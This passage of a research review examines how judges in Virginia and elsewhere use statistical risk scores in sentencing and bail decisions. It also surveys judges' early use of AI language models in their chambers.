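The sentencing data lend some support to judges who blame a shortage of money, though judges might be expected to blame that before their own habits. In a related analysis, the researchers found that courts in areas with more mental health and drug treatment imposed substantially more alternatives to jail. This is only a correlation, and places that pay for treatment may also have judges who believe in it.

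The survey also included a question about a possible rule requiring judges to explain in writing why they had refused an alternative to a low-risk offender. Six in ten judges expected it to increase the use of alternatives, yet two-thirds opposed it. Several objected to the paperwork, which one estimated would take three to ten minutes per explanation. That is a fair complaint from a busy court, but the answers also imply that many judges thought they or their colleagues were refusing alternatives in cases where they would struggle to defend the refusal, or at least would not take the time to explain it.

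### What the score changed

Comparing low-risk offenders with the rest cannot show whether the tick influenced judges, because people with low scores have shorter criminal records and judges would have treated many of them leniently anyway. The economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac therefore looked at defendants close to the cutoff. Defendants a point below it are much like those a point above it, but only those below get a tick, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff probably comes from the tick.

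They found that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Defendants on either side had similar ages, recent convictions and recommended sentences, which suggests that prosecutors had not skewed the result by lowering the scores of defendants they favoured.

Stevenson and Doleac then asked whether the tool had changed sentencing overall. They compared sentences in the years before and after it was introduced, using defendants who did not qualify for it to account for other changes over that period. Sentences fell by about 7 per cent for the fifth of eligible defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest. Eligible defendants as a group were as likely to be locked up as before, and for as long.

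Legislators had wanted a tool that would only reduce punishment. But once some defendants had a ticked box on their cover sheets, judges seem to have treated an unticked box as a warning. Critics in Pennsylvania later feared that "high-risk" labels would have the same effect, though Virginia's cover sheet did not call anyone high risk.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison places from safer to riskier people reduced crime, a benefit that might still have made the tool worthwhile. In their main estimate, the share of offenders convicted of a new felony within three years rose by about one percentage point. Few of the other periods and measures they tried showed a clear change in either direction. The most favourable result was a slight fall in new charges over five to seven years, but sentences in that sample had also become about 4 per cent longer, and people cannot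 commit crimes in the community while they are in prison.

One reason may be that reoffending is hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac built their own statistical model, and its predictions explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in who reoffended, even under ideal conditions. The commission's later checks confirmed that the official score did separate groups with different reoffending rates. In its 2012 study, 12 per cent of lower-risk drug offenders and 44 per cent of higher-risk ones were convicted of another felony within three years. A judge who has read the defendant's criminal record may already know much of what produces that difference.

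The economists also concluded that judges used the scores less over time, which suggests they did not find them very helpful. The share of recommendations that judges followed did not fall in the same way. It was 44 per cent in the early years, 42 per cent in 2016 and 49 per cent in 2025. Both findings can be true because a judge who has stopped looking at the recommendations will still give probation to many people who happen to have received one.

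### The opposite result for sex offenders

The tool for sex offenders, introduced in 2001, can only make the guidelines harsher. A score of 28 points raises the top of the range by 50 per cent, 34 points doubles it and 44 points quadruples it. Offenders just above the first threshold received sentences about 34 per cent longer than those just below. Yet after the tool's introduction, average sentences for rape fell by about 24 per cent relative to sentences for other crimes.

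Several judges suggested an explanation to Stevenson and Doleac. Judges in Virginia need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years, and a judge who is lenient to a rapist who then reoffends may lose the job. The judge can point to a low score as a second opinion. The economists call this the Willie Horton hypothesis, after an offender featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. This explanation fits the figures better than the idea that judges learned they had overestimated how dangerous sex offenders were, since the score ranks offenders but does not give their chance of reoffending. But there were few rape cases, and the evidence for the motive is what judges told the researchers.

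If the explanation is right, some judges valued the score because it protected their discretion from politicians. Scottish judges wanted a sentencing database for a similar reason.

### Leniency towards the young

Judges most clearly used their own judgment with defendants under 23. Stevenson and Doleac found that, among people with the same risk score and the same recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23. This held both for people recommended for diversion and for people who were not, of whom judges diverted only 16 per cent on average.

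The tool still disadvantaged young defendants. After it was introduced, their chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Judges protected them from most of the effect by not always following the tool's recommendations. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the rise was 15 points, and young defendants' sentences lengthened by about half relative to those of older defendants.

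If sentencing should only prevent crime, this is a harmful mistake, because young people do reoffend more. But the judges may have been making a moral judgment. If two men aged 20 and 45 have the same criminal record and commit the same fraud, the younger is more likely to offend again. He is also likely to be more impulsive and more easily led by friends, and he has had less time to learn from experience, so many people would blame him less. His age is a reason for a longer sentence if the aim is to prevent crime, but for a shorter one if the aim is to give him what he deserves, so a judge can fully accept the prediction and still give him probation.

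This view allows a judge to consider risk. The criminologist Norval Morris argued that what an offender deserves should limit the punishment, and that courts may consider risk within that limit. If youth reduces blame, it also lowers the limit, and a high risk score cannot justify going above it. Every American state already accepts part of this reasoning by having a separate justice system for children, and people are not yet fully mature when they move into the adult system at 18.

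The best objection to leniency for young defendants is that some people will be victims of crimes that prison would have prevented. Stevenson and Doleac found that imprisonment reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing among defendants near the cutoff, though they did not establish this for young defendants in particular. Their results do not support the reply, which judges sometimes give, that prison turns young people into worse criminals. A judge who is lenient because young people are less to blame does not need to show that prison is harmful, but should admit that leniency may lead to more crime.

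The evidence that judges had moral reasons for departing from the score is indirect, because nobody asked them why they did so in these cases. If they had been correcting the score with better information about risk, their departures should have matched the predictions of the economists' own model, and they did not. But that model also used only recorded facts, so it could not account for something a judge had noticed in court. Judges were also more lenient to women and to unemployed people than to others with the same scores. For the unemployed, at least, this looks more like mercy than forecasting, because the tool counted unemployment as a sign of risk.

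If judges know that a person is high-risk and are lenient for another reason, their leniency is not an error of prediction, though some studies treat it as one, and a more accurate score will not change their minds. Virginia could remove age from the score, but the score would then predict less well. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write in the published version of their article that strict adherence to the tool would have reduced incarceration but led to longer sentences for young people.

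### Differences by race

The same discretion looks worse when the defendants are black. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classed as low risk than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. The score did not use race. The factors that contributed most to the gap were prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out an increase of up to 12 per cent in black defendants' relative sentence length. Judges had sentenced black defendants more harshly before the tool existed, so relying partly on the score instead of their own judgment did not necessarily widen the gap.

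Racial gaps did widen among the half of judges whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff, with black defendants' sentences lengthening by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. This was partly due to the scores themselves, but judges also showed more leniency to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. This part of the study was exploratory, and estimates for individual judges are rough. The finding is still a reason not to assume that every departure from a risk tool is a considered act of mercy. Reoffending also did not fall among the defendants these judges sentenced, although these judges had responded most to the tool.

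### The range and the tick compared

According to the commission, 81.4 per cent of sentences complied with the guidelines in the year to June 2025. That figure overstates strict compliance, because it includes sentences that came close to the range and some that amounted to time already served. Since 2021, judges have also been able to lower the bottom of the range, often to zero, for a defendant who accepted responsibility or showed remorse. About 9 per cent of sentences complied only because of that change.

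It is fairer to look only at the type of sentence, since the tick is also about the type of sentence.

| What the forms recommended | Share who received it |
|---|---|
| Guidelines: no prison or jail | 71.6% |
| Guidelines: up to six months | 71.8% |
| Guidelines: more than six months | 75.9% |
| Risk assessment: an alternative | 49.3% |

The gap is still large. A general dislike of outside guidance cannot explain it, because the same judges received both recommendations on one set of forms, designed by one commission. Most of them also did not object to considering risk. One recommendation was a rule and the other rested on a prediction, but several other differences between them could also have produced the gap.

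The guideline ranges started from past practice, so a judge who sentenced as judges always had would often comply without trying, whereas following the tick meant changing that practice. The tick applied only to people for whom the guidelines had already recommended prison or jail, and their cases were on average more serious than those in the first row of the table. Following it also depended on treatment places that many areas lacked, while a judge who followed a guideline recommendation of prison did not have to find a treatment place.

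Judges must give a written reason for departing from the range, but they can ignore the tick without giving a reason or lowering their compliance rate. Among the 4,225 offenders with risk assessments in 2025, 88 per cent of sentences counted as compliant, including those where the judge disregarded a tick and imposed the usual prison term. The legislature has considered compliance when reappointing judges since 2009, but this gives them no reason to follow the tick. It also cannot explain why they follow the range, because compliance was already around 80 per cent in the early 2000s.

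Prosecutors also complicate the comparison, because some of what looks like judges' resistance to the risk tool may come from them. Guilty pleas account for about 90 per cent of cases, and in many of them the judge only approves an agreed sentence. The most common reason judges gave for departing from the guidelines, in either direction, was that they had accepted a plea agreement.

Virginia is therefore good evidence that judges can welcome sentencing guidance and still make limited use of a prediction, but not that they do so because it is a prediction. The commission could learn more by requiring judges in some randomly chosen circuits to give written reasons when they ignore a tick, and by paying for more treatment in others. If requiring reasons closed most of the gap, the most likely cause would be the tick's weak position on the form, whereas if more treatment closed it, the judges'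 own explanation would be right.

### The tool today

The nonviolent risk assessment is still in use, but the commission has replaced the 2002 version with two, one for drug offenders and one for theft and fraud, and removed employment and marital status from the scoring. Stevenson and Doleac found that this revision changed neither incarceration rates nor racial gaps. In the year to June 2025, the tool recommended alternatives for 49 per cent of the offenders it assessed, almost twice the share that legislators originally aimed to divert. About a third of the alternatives that judges then imposed were jail terms in place of prison.

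Judges now make little use of the harsher ranges for sex offenders. In 2025 the tool raised the top of the range for 61 people convicted of rape and similar crimes. No judge chose a sentence within the added part, though six offenders received sentences above it.

The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission has also approved a study to bring all its guidelines into line with current sentencing. If judges have become more willing to use probation for minor drug and property crimes, the new ranges should recommend prison or jail less often. Fewer defendants would then need a risk score to avoid incarceration.

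## Bail hearings in the United States: selective use of risk scores

Judges in Virginia could believe a risk score and still be lenient, because a sentence also reflects what the offender deserves. Bail judges have less freedom to do this, because the law usually requires them to consider little except whether the defendant would miss court or commit a crime if released, which is almost exactly what a bail score estimates. They are also short of time and information, which gives them more reason than sentencing judges to welcome a prediction, but they use the scores selectively.

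### Five minutes and a file

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that nearly five million jailed defendants go through bail hearings each year. The judge can keep the defendant in jail, release him on conditions such as cash bail, a curfew or electronic monitoring, or release him on a promise to return. Court staff in four large counties told Esthappan that a hearing could last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often five. One judge received each defendant's report only when the case was called. Judges in three of the counties complained of a shortage of public defenders, which left some defendants without a lawyer to speak in their favour.

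Pretrial officers check defendants' backgrounds and supervise many of them after release. They prepare the score from court and police records and sometimes from an interview in jail. The tools in all four counties used age, current charges and criminal record, and three also included drug or alcohol use and education or employment. By 2022, eleven states used bail tools throughout their courts, as did 228 counties in other states.

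### Judges who felt watched

Angèle Christin compared criminal courts with online newsrooms in a 2017 article, and she and Sarah Brayne compared the courts with the police in 2021. According to Esthappan's summary of their work, judges in one southern county saw risk scores as a way of overseeing their discretion, felt deskilled by the scores, and in effect ignored them.

The fear of oversight is understandable, because once every file contains a recommendation, a court administrator can count how often each judge goes against it. These judges knew about the recommendations they were ignoring, while many judges in Pennsylvania barely knew that their tool existed.

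Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organisation rather than remove it. If judges follow the score, whoever fills in the form makes the important choices. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, shows how much choice that person can have. She interviewed 74 people, 48 of them in Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the same bail tool (a different one from the state's sentencing tools). An officer works out the defendant's risk level, then uses a chart to find the recommendation for that level and type of charge. Officers may disagree with the recommendation if they give the court a written reason.

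Officers can also change the result without telling anyone. The tool treats a defendant as employed if he works at least 20 hours a week or is the main carer for a child or relative. One officer told Riley that he did not care whether the defendant paid tax on the work, because he thought what mattered was whether the job structured the person's time. If a defendant does 25 hours of roofing a week for cash, this officer would record him as employed. A stricter colleague might not, and the judge could then receive a different recommendation.

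Jail staff also have some influence, because a defendant who is not interviewed gets no score. Officers in one Virginia jurisdiction suspected jail staff of falsely reporting that defendants had declined an interview, to avoid the trouble of arranging one. A public defender told Riley that a note saying a defendant had not cooperated counts against the defendant in court.

Riley's interviews show that this discretion exists, but not how often it changes a recommendation. The tools did not create all of it, since someone has always had to decide what a judge hears about a defendant's job. But a judge who hears about the roofing can ask about it, which a risk level alone does not allow. Officers also disagree with the tools openly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that pretrial officers in a large mid-Atlantic city recommended going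 against the tool in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to detain someone.

### When judges use a score and when they dismiss it

Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44 per cent of those assigned to bail hearings in the four counties. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. The same judges welcomed the scores in some cases and dismissed them in others, though Esthappan had expected each judge to do one or the other.

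The judges relied on scores most when they were rushed. One doubted the accuracy of her county's scores, which depended partly on what defendants said about themselves, but still found very high and very low scores useful. Another said that a high score made him look for the reasons behind it, to see whether he agreed. He also said that the score helped most when he had run into court without reading the file, which is when he was least able to notice if it was wrong.

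Judges dismissed scores that did not match their view of the charge. One described a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long record gave him a high score. She refused to impose the strict conditions that the pretrial officer recommended. The same judge worried that the tool did not account for extended magazines, which let a gun fire more rounds without reloading. Months later, Esthappan watched her hear the case of a defendant who had used one. She interrupted his lawyer, who was pointing to the low score, and ordered the defendant detained.

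She may have been right, because a score gives the chance of another arrest, not the harm a new crime would cause. A judge may reasonably worry more about a 5 per cent chance of a shooting than a 40 per cent chance of shoplifting. But judges also seem to get the chance itself wrong when a charge is serious. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared bail decisions with a machine-learning model's predictions. Judges tended to treat low-risk defendants as high-risk if the current charge was serious, and were most likely to release high-risk defendants if it was minor. The study's main outcome was failure to appear in court, which a serious charge does not necessarily make more likely.

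### How a score can protect a judge

Several judges Esthappan interviewed feared that a defendant they had released would appear on the news. In one county, where judges stand for re-election, they had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might be in it the next day. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then hurts a person, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble.

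A low score makes a mistaken release easier to defend, as some Virginia judges said of sex offence cases. One of Esthappan's judges admitted that when a victim wanted someone locked up, he sometimes cited the score to justify release. He could then say that the statute and the evidence required the decision, rather than appear to be acting out of sympathy for the defendant. Many of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When judges then went against a score, they said they were doing so "despite" it and moved on to their own view of the case.

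A low score makes it safer for a judge to release a defendant, while a high score makes it riskier, because a judge who releases the defendant anyway has ignored a written warning. Jailing a low-scoring defendant carries no such risk, because there will be no crime after release to blame the judge for. Scores therefore do little to discourage judges from jailing anyone.

Esthappan concludes that judges mainly used scores to legitimise punitive decisions. Their incentives make this plausible, but the examples are more mixed. The judge who most openly used scores as cover did so to release people, and the judge who dismissed them did so once to be lenient and once to be strict. Esthappan did not measure how the scores affected outcomes, so the interviews are stronger evidence that judges cite scores selectively than that doing so leads to harsher decisions.

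Judges' views of the score also depended on how much they trusted the pretrial officers who prepared it. Judges in the southern county hardly knew these officers and were more sceptical of the score.

### What judges say about agreeing with scores

Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey, led by the sociologist Matthew DeMichele, in which 63 per cent of judges said they always or often agreed with bail scores, and 79 per cent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow recommendations they don't fully agree with, perhaps because a recommendation offers them protection.

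For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that were among the first to adopt the Public Safety Assessment, a common bail tool based on nine factors. All the judges found some value in it, but even the most enthusiastic thought it was especially useful for younger, less experienced colleagues. In their own cases, they said, it mostly confirmed what they had already decided. One called it "fantastic" for judges who did not feel confident enough to go deeper, but saw no need to rely on it himself. Judges in Pennsylvania had made similar comments about a tool that most of them never used.

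The judges gave several reasons for disagreeing with the tool. Some wanted police reports and the victim's statement in domestic violence cases. One thought it counterproductive to jail people who kept returning to court for public nuisance offences, whom the tool rated as very high risk because they often missed hearings. Another found it hard to accept the release of a burglar whom the data showed to be safe. One judge guessed that judges are right 50 per cent of the time, the tool 60 per cent, and the two together about 80 per cent. DeMichele and colleagues did not test this guess, but many courts hope for a similar improvement when they give judges a score and let them override it.

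Judges sounded more hostile in January 2020, when the National Judicial College, which trains American judges, asked them whether artificial intelligence held promise "to remove bias from bail and sentencing decisions". Fine, Le and Miller (2023) analysed the answers in *Content Analysis of Judges' Sentiments Toward Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment Tools*. Of 381 judges, 64 per cent said no. The 168 judges who added comments made 325 separate points, which the researchers sorted by theme.

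| Theme of the comment | Number of statements |
|---|---|
| Some factors need human understanding | 84 |
| Doubts about the data or the programming | 73 |
| Judicial discretion matters most | 61 |
| The tools could be useful | 48 |
| Fear of replacement by computers | 30 |
| AI would make bias worse | 26 |
| AI might reduce judges' own bias | 18 |

The question does not really test for algorithm aversion, which is how Fine and colleagues interpret the answers. A judge who doubts that software trained on biased arrest records will remove bias may still want to see its predictions. The phrase "artificial intelligence" may also have put off some judges who would accept a nine-item points table. The poll did not include a question about whether the judges had ever used a risk tool, and those with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. The 61 statements about discretion are more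 informative, because judges raised the subject themselves.

### Kentucky: a recommendation that lost its force

Kentucky gave risk scores more legal weight than most states did. It required bail judges to consult them and made release without money bail the default for lower-risk defendants. A judge who wanted money bail for such a defendant therefore had to go against a recommendation as well as a score.

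*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a study of Kentucky bail decisions by the economist Albright, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. If judges would otherwise have been lenient to 50 out of 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient to between 65 and 70. The recommendation had this effect independently of the risk prediction, and Albright thinks this is probably because it changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. This fits what Esthappan's judges said about protection.

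But a tool's influence can fade. Megan Stevenson, one of the two economists who studied Virginia's sentencing tool, evaluated Kentucky's bail tool in 2018. According to Esthappan, she found that judges' use of it rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when officials lost their initial enthusiasm. Riley notes a similar pattern in other evaluations, which often found that a tool had a negligible effect on the number of people in jail. Where a tool did reduce that number, the reduction sometimes began to shrink within months. A law requiring judges to consult a score cannot stop its influence from fading, because a judge can comply by glancing at it.

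Judges may also override scores unequally. Green cites several studies, including Albright's earlier work on Kentucky, in which judges were often harsher towards black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. A default of release can then widen the racial gap even if the scores are fair. For example, if 100 black and 100 white defendants are all recommended for release, and judges reject the recommendation for 40 of the black defendants and 30 of the white ones, ten more black defendants than white ones lose its benefit. Some of that difference could come from facts the score leaves out, such as a weapon. The wider evidence is less clear than Green suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, though the reviewers complained that few of the studies were good.

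### Do judges catch the tool's mistakes?

Courts and legislatures often defend risk tools by saying that the judge can always disagree, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in Loomis's case. Green replies that American judges regularly disagree, but typically in harmful ways. In several jurisdictions they have often detained people despite recommendations to release them.

This seems to conflict with his worry that people defer too much to computers, but both could be true of people who cannot tell a good prediction from a bad one. Suppose a tool is wrong for 20 of 100 defendants, and a judge overrides it in 20 cases chosen at random. On average, she will correct four mistakes and make 16 new ones, leaving 32. If she never overrides the tool, all 20 of its mistakes remain. Her overrides reduce the number of mistakes only if she makes most of them in cases where the tool is wrong.

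Green cites experiments in which explaining a tool to its users, as policymakers often suggest, made them trust its wrong recommendations more. He would instead require agencies to publish evidence that human oversight works and to get public approval before they adopt a tool.

A high rate of overrides does not by itself prove Green's point. A judge who detains many people against a tool's advice may be making no error and may just prefer a stricter standard than the tool's designers did. Angelova and colleagues found a way to separate preference from error, using 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool rated defendants from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest and recommended detention only for those who scored 6.

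| Tool's recommendation | Share of cases | Cases with the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 84% | 12% |
| Detain | 16% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 18% |

The researchers counted a defendant as detained if he could not pay his bail, so some of these overrides may not have been deliberate. The overall agreement of 82 per cent is also weak evidence of the tool's influence, because judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and a judge who released that share at random would have matched the tool's recommendation about 72 per cent of the time. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detain, which is better evidence of influence.

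To measure skill, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Imagine a judge who releases 80 of every 100 defendants, 16 of whom (20 per cent) miss court or face a new arrest. If the tool had chosen the 80 people with the lowest scores instead, perhaps only 14 of them (17.5 per cent) would have done so. The cost of the judge's discretion is the difference between the two misconduct rates:

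*judge's rate − tool's rate = 20 − 17.5 = 2.5 percentage points*

A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the tool gets a difference of zero, even if the judge is stricter or more lenient than the designers.

This judge will have jailed some of the 80 people the tool would have released, so nobody can observe how they would have behaved if freed. The researchers estimated this from other judges' decisions. Like the studies of federal sentencing, they relied on the nearly random assignment of cases. Suppose that, among people with scores low enough for the tool to release them, judges who freed 80 per cent saw a misconduct rate of 15.5 per cent and judges who freed 90 per cent saw a rate of 16.5 per cent. Extending a straight line through those points gives an estimate of 17.5 per cent for a judge who freed them all.

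Judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. For most judges, the judge and the tool together were therefore less accurate than the tool alone, the opposite of what DeMichele's interviewee had guessed.

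### The judges who beat the tool

The remaining 10 per cent of judges improved on the tool's decisions. They were no more experienced than the others, which counts against the common belief among judges that scores are mainly for beginners. Their political affiliations were also similar to those of the other judges, and they were spread evenly between strict and lenient. Far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement, which was the one notable difference.

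Both groups used the recorded facts similarly and overrode the tool about equally often. They differed in how they used information that the tool ignored. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After hearing a case about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges cared more about mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) reported that the weaker judges also widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants of equal risk, while the better judges generally narrowed it.

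Defenders of judicial discretion are therefore right that some judges notice useful things a tool misses. But a court could not easily use the study to decide which judges should keep their discretion, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show who uses it well. Asking judges to rate themselves would not help much either, because so many of them place themselves in the top half.

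The law in this city allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct in bail decisions. This weakens the defence that their decisions involve more than prediction, though it is a good defence of leniency towards young offenders in Virginia. The results were also similar when the researchers looked separately at missed court dates, new arrests and violent crime.

A better objection is that the city gave judges little chance to show skill. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, the defendant appeared by video from jail, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Judges might learn more relevant facts in a proper hearing, though they would also see more irrelevant details.

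The case for letting judges override a tool also depends on the tool's quality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues in which the Public Safety Assessment, used alone, made more errors than human judges did, in particular by recommending cash bail more often for people who would not have reoffended. By contrast, simulations suggested that using Kleinberg's machine-learning model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime.

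### A randomised trial and a review of the evidence

The best evidence on what changes when a court starts using a risk tool comes from the first randomised trial of one in a working court, which covered 1,891 cases. Comparing judges with a tool does not show this. In the trial, judges received the Public Safety Assessment in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. When they had it, they followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. But they were about as likely as without it to jail people who would not have reoffended and to release people who did. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

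The 70 per cent figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it. The trial does not support the fear that judges will blindly follow a score, but it also gives courts little reason to expect that buying such a tool will improve decisions.

The trial is one reason Dyevre and Shahvaroughi judge that risk tools have at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Their review includes one figure that looks larger. Jodi Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies in 2019 and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 per cent lower with a tool. If a court had been jailing half of its defendants, that would reduce the share to about 39 per cent. This result deserves less weight because more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

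The review covers only a few tools, nearly all of them American, and does not show whether better technology would produce different results. A modest average effect can also hide larger effects on particular defendants. In the mid-Atlantic city, a defendant just above the detention cutoff was much less likely to be released than one just below it, although their scores could differ by a single point.

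## Language models in judges' chambers

Legislatures and court administrators decided that judges should see risk scores, but language models, programs such as ChatGPT that write text on request, have often reached judges more informally. A judge may try one at home or find one built into the legal database she already uses. She can choose the task, ignore the answer and tell nobody. Because judges have this choice, the tasks they hand over or refuse to hand over are a clue to which parts of the job they most want to keep.

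### What US federal judges use them for

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, emailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges drawn from 1,738 active federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, just over 60 per cent had used an AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. Judges used the legal publishers' tools more than general ones. The most used were Westlaw's AI research tools, which 38.4 per cent had used, followed by ChatGPT, at 28.6 per cent. The publishers' tools can search real cases, which makes them less likely to cite an invented one, though they can still misstate what a case decided.

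| Task | Judges who used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Drafting letters, emails and other papers not filed in a case | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other case documents | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other case documents | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last row represents two judges. Most of the others who used AI kept it away from anything they would sign.

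A third of the judges permitted their staff to use AI, 20.4 per cent formally prohibited it, 17.6 per cent discouraged it and 24.1 per cent had no official policy. These answers make judges look more divided than they are. Two judges who gave opposite answers, for example, may have almost the same rule for their clerks. One "permitted and encouraged" AI but banned its use for generating the content of orders and opinions. The other "formally prohibited" it but let clerks use it for research on Westlaw.

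Judges reported more use of AI for research by others in their chambers (39.8 per cent) than by themselves, and several were unsure whether their clerks used it. A judge who never uses a language model may therefore still read a memo that began as a model's answer. One clerk, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo on a question she had already researched, and ten of the 11 cases it cited did not exist.

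The margin of error is about nine percentage points, but the 390 judges who did not answer are a bigger problem. The share of AI users among all 502 judges could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if none of the 390 had ever used AI, to 91 per cent, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but Jaitley and colleagues could not tell whether enthusiasts or sceptics were more willing to reply. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. When the questionnaire listed products by name, 38 per cent of judges had used none of them, yet 51 per cent later ticked "I don't use AI in my work". The survey was not specifically about sentencing, and 31 of the 112 respondents were bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence anyone.

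Judges were almost evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the courts. Unlike judges commenting on risk tools, hardly any complained about losing discretion, probably because nobody had told them to use the models. They worried about false citations, and one wrote that publishing an opinion with invented cases would be grounds to consider resigning. Another had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified.

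Some judges also feared deskilling. One very concerned judge foresaw "a sea change of atrophying judicial skills", and another pointed out that the students of 2025 will be the law clerks of 2030. These judges feared that they and their clerks would give up their skills because the tool was convenient, not because a manager had imposed it.

Several judges worried more about other people's habits than their own. One would not have been concerned if all judges and clerks were careful, but thought nobody could count on that. This resembles the way judges rank themselves above their colleagues, but the worry has some basis, since American judges had recently issued opinions containing AI errors.

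### What judges want to keep

Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held three hour-long focus groups with 12 judges in Britain for *Interacting with AI at Work*. Five sat on the UK Supreme Court, five on the High Court, one on the Court of Appeal and one in the county court. The judges saw uses for AI across most of their work, from managing cases to rewriting a judgment for a child. All three groups wanted people to make the decision itself, but judges disagreed about which earlier steps they could delegate.

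Most of the Supreme Court judges insisted on writing their own judgments. One would let an assistant prepare a chronology but would still go back to the original documents when writing. Another doubted that AI could replace this work, partly because judges enjoy writing in their own style. They were more willing to delegate the summary of the facts, because the facts are settled by the time a case reaches the highest court, and one judge found setting them out "extremely tedious". A judge who mostly hears county court cases would keep that task, because establishing the facts in a trial means deciding who is telling the truth. This judge called it the main part of the job.

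A court administrator who wants to automate routine work therefore can't rely on one judge's idea of what is routine. Solovey and colleagues suggest that help with drafting may suit the busier lower courts better. But only one of their 12 participants came from the county court, and lower-court judges might value writing as much as higher-court judges do.

The judges also distinguished between kinds of case. One could accept a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car, but struggled to see a role for AI in deciding whether to send someone to prison or take away their children. Some thought a hearing before a person helps the loser accept the result. One judge imagined society insisting on principle that humans decide child protection cases, even if AI would decide them better. Someone in the same discussion warned that 15 years of automated decisions elsewhere might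 change what people expect.

Another objection concerned disagreement among judges. The Supreme Court usually sits in panels of five, and its members discuss each case before and after the hearing. One judge presumed that there would be no point in a panel of machines. A judge who dissents has a reason that the other four must answer. A model asked the same question five times would sometimes give different answers, but only because of random variation in how it generates text.

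Dhungel and Heine (2024), in *Cui bono?*, asked 20 German judges to imagine their courts in 2040. The judges expected more digital procedures and various uses of AI, but they disagreed about whether AI would affect their independence and whether a machine's decision should prevail over a judge's if it were better. Overall, they leaned towards a positive view. In a Portuguese survey that Solovey and colleagues cite, judges were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks. Together with the American answers, these findings suggest that judges in several legal systems distinguish between AI that helps them and AI that decides, though they draw the line in different places.

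### Telling judges that AI enhances their role

Judges' willingness to use AI may also depend on how it is presented to them. In *Judging AI*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Nevada, Reno, Fine (2025) tested this by randomly assigning judges one of three messages. The first presented AI as a way to enhance the judge's professional role, the second emphasised efficiency and the third was neutral. The judges then rated how useful and trustworthy they found AI and how willing they were to adopt it. They also answered questions about how strongly they identified with their profession.

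An article with the same title, *Judging AI*, gives the results for 317 judges, whose average age was 60, recruited through the National Judicial College. Judges who read the role message rated AI higher. The effect sizes are in η² (eta squared), the share of the total variation in answers that the messages account for.

| What judges rated | η² |
|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.06 |
| Willingness to adopt AI | 0.04 |
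| Trust | 0.02 |

Suppose the three groups were the same size, the efficiency and neutral groups answered alike, and the ratings followed a bell curve. An η² of 0.06 would then mean that the average judge in the role group rated AI as more useful than about 70 per cent of judges in the other two groups did, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. For trust, the figure would be about 62 per cent. The short message therefore made a noticeable difference to how useful judges found AI, but a small one to how far they trusted it.

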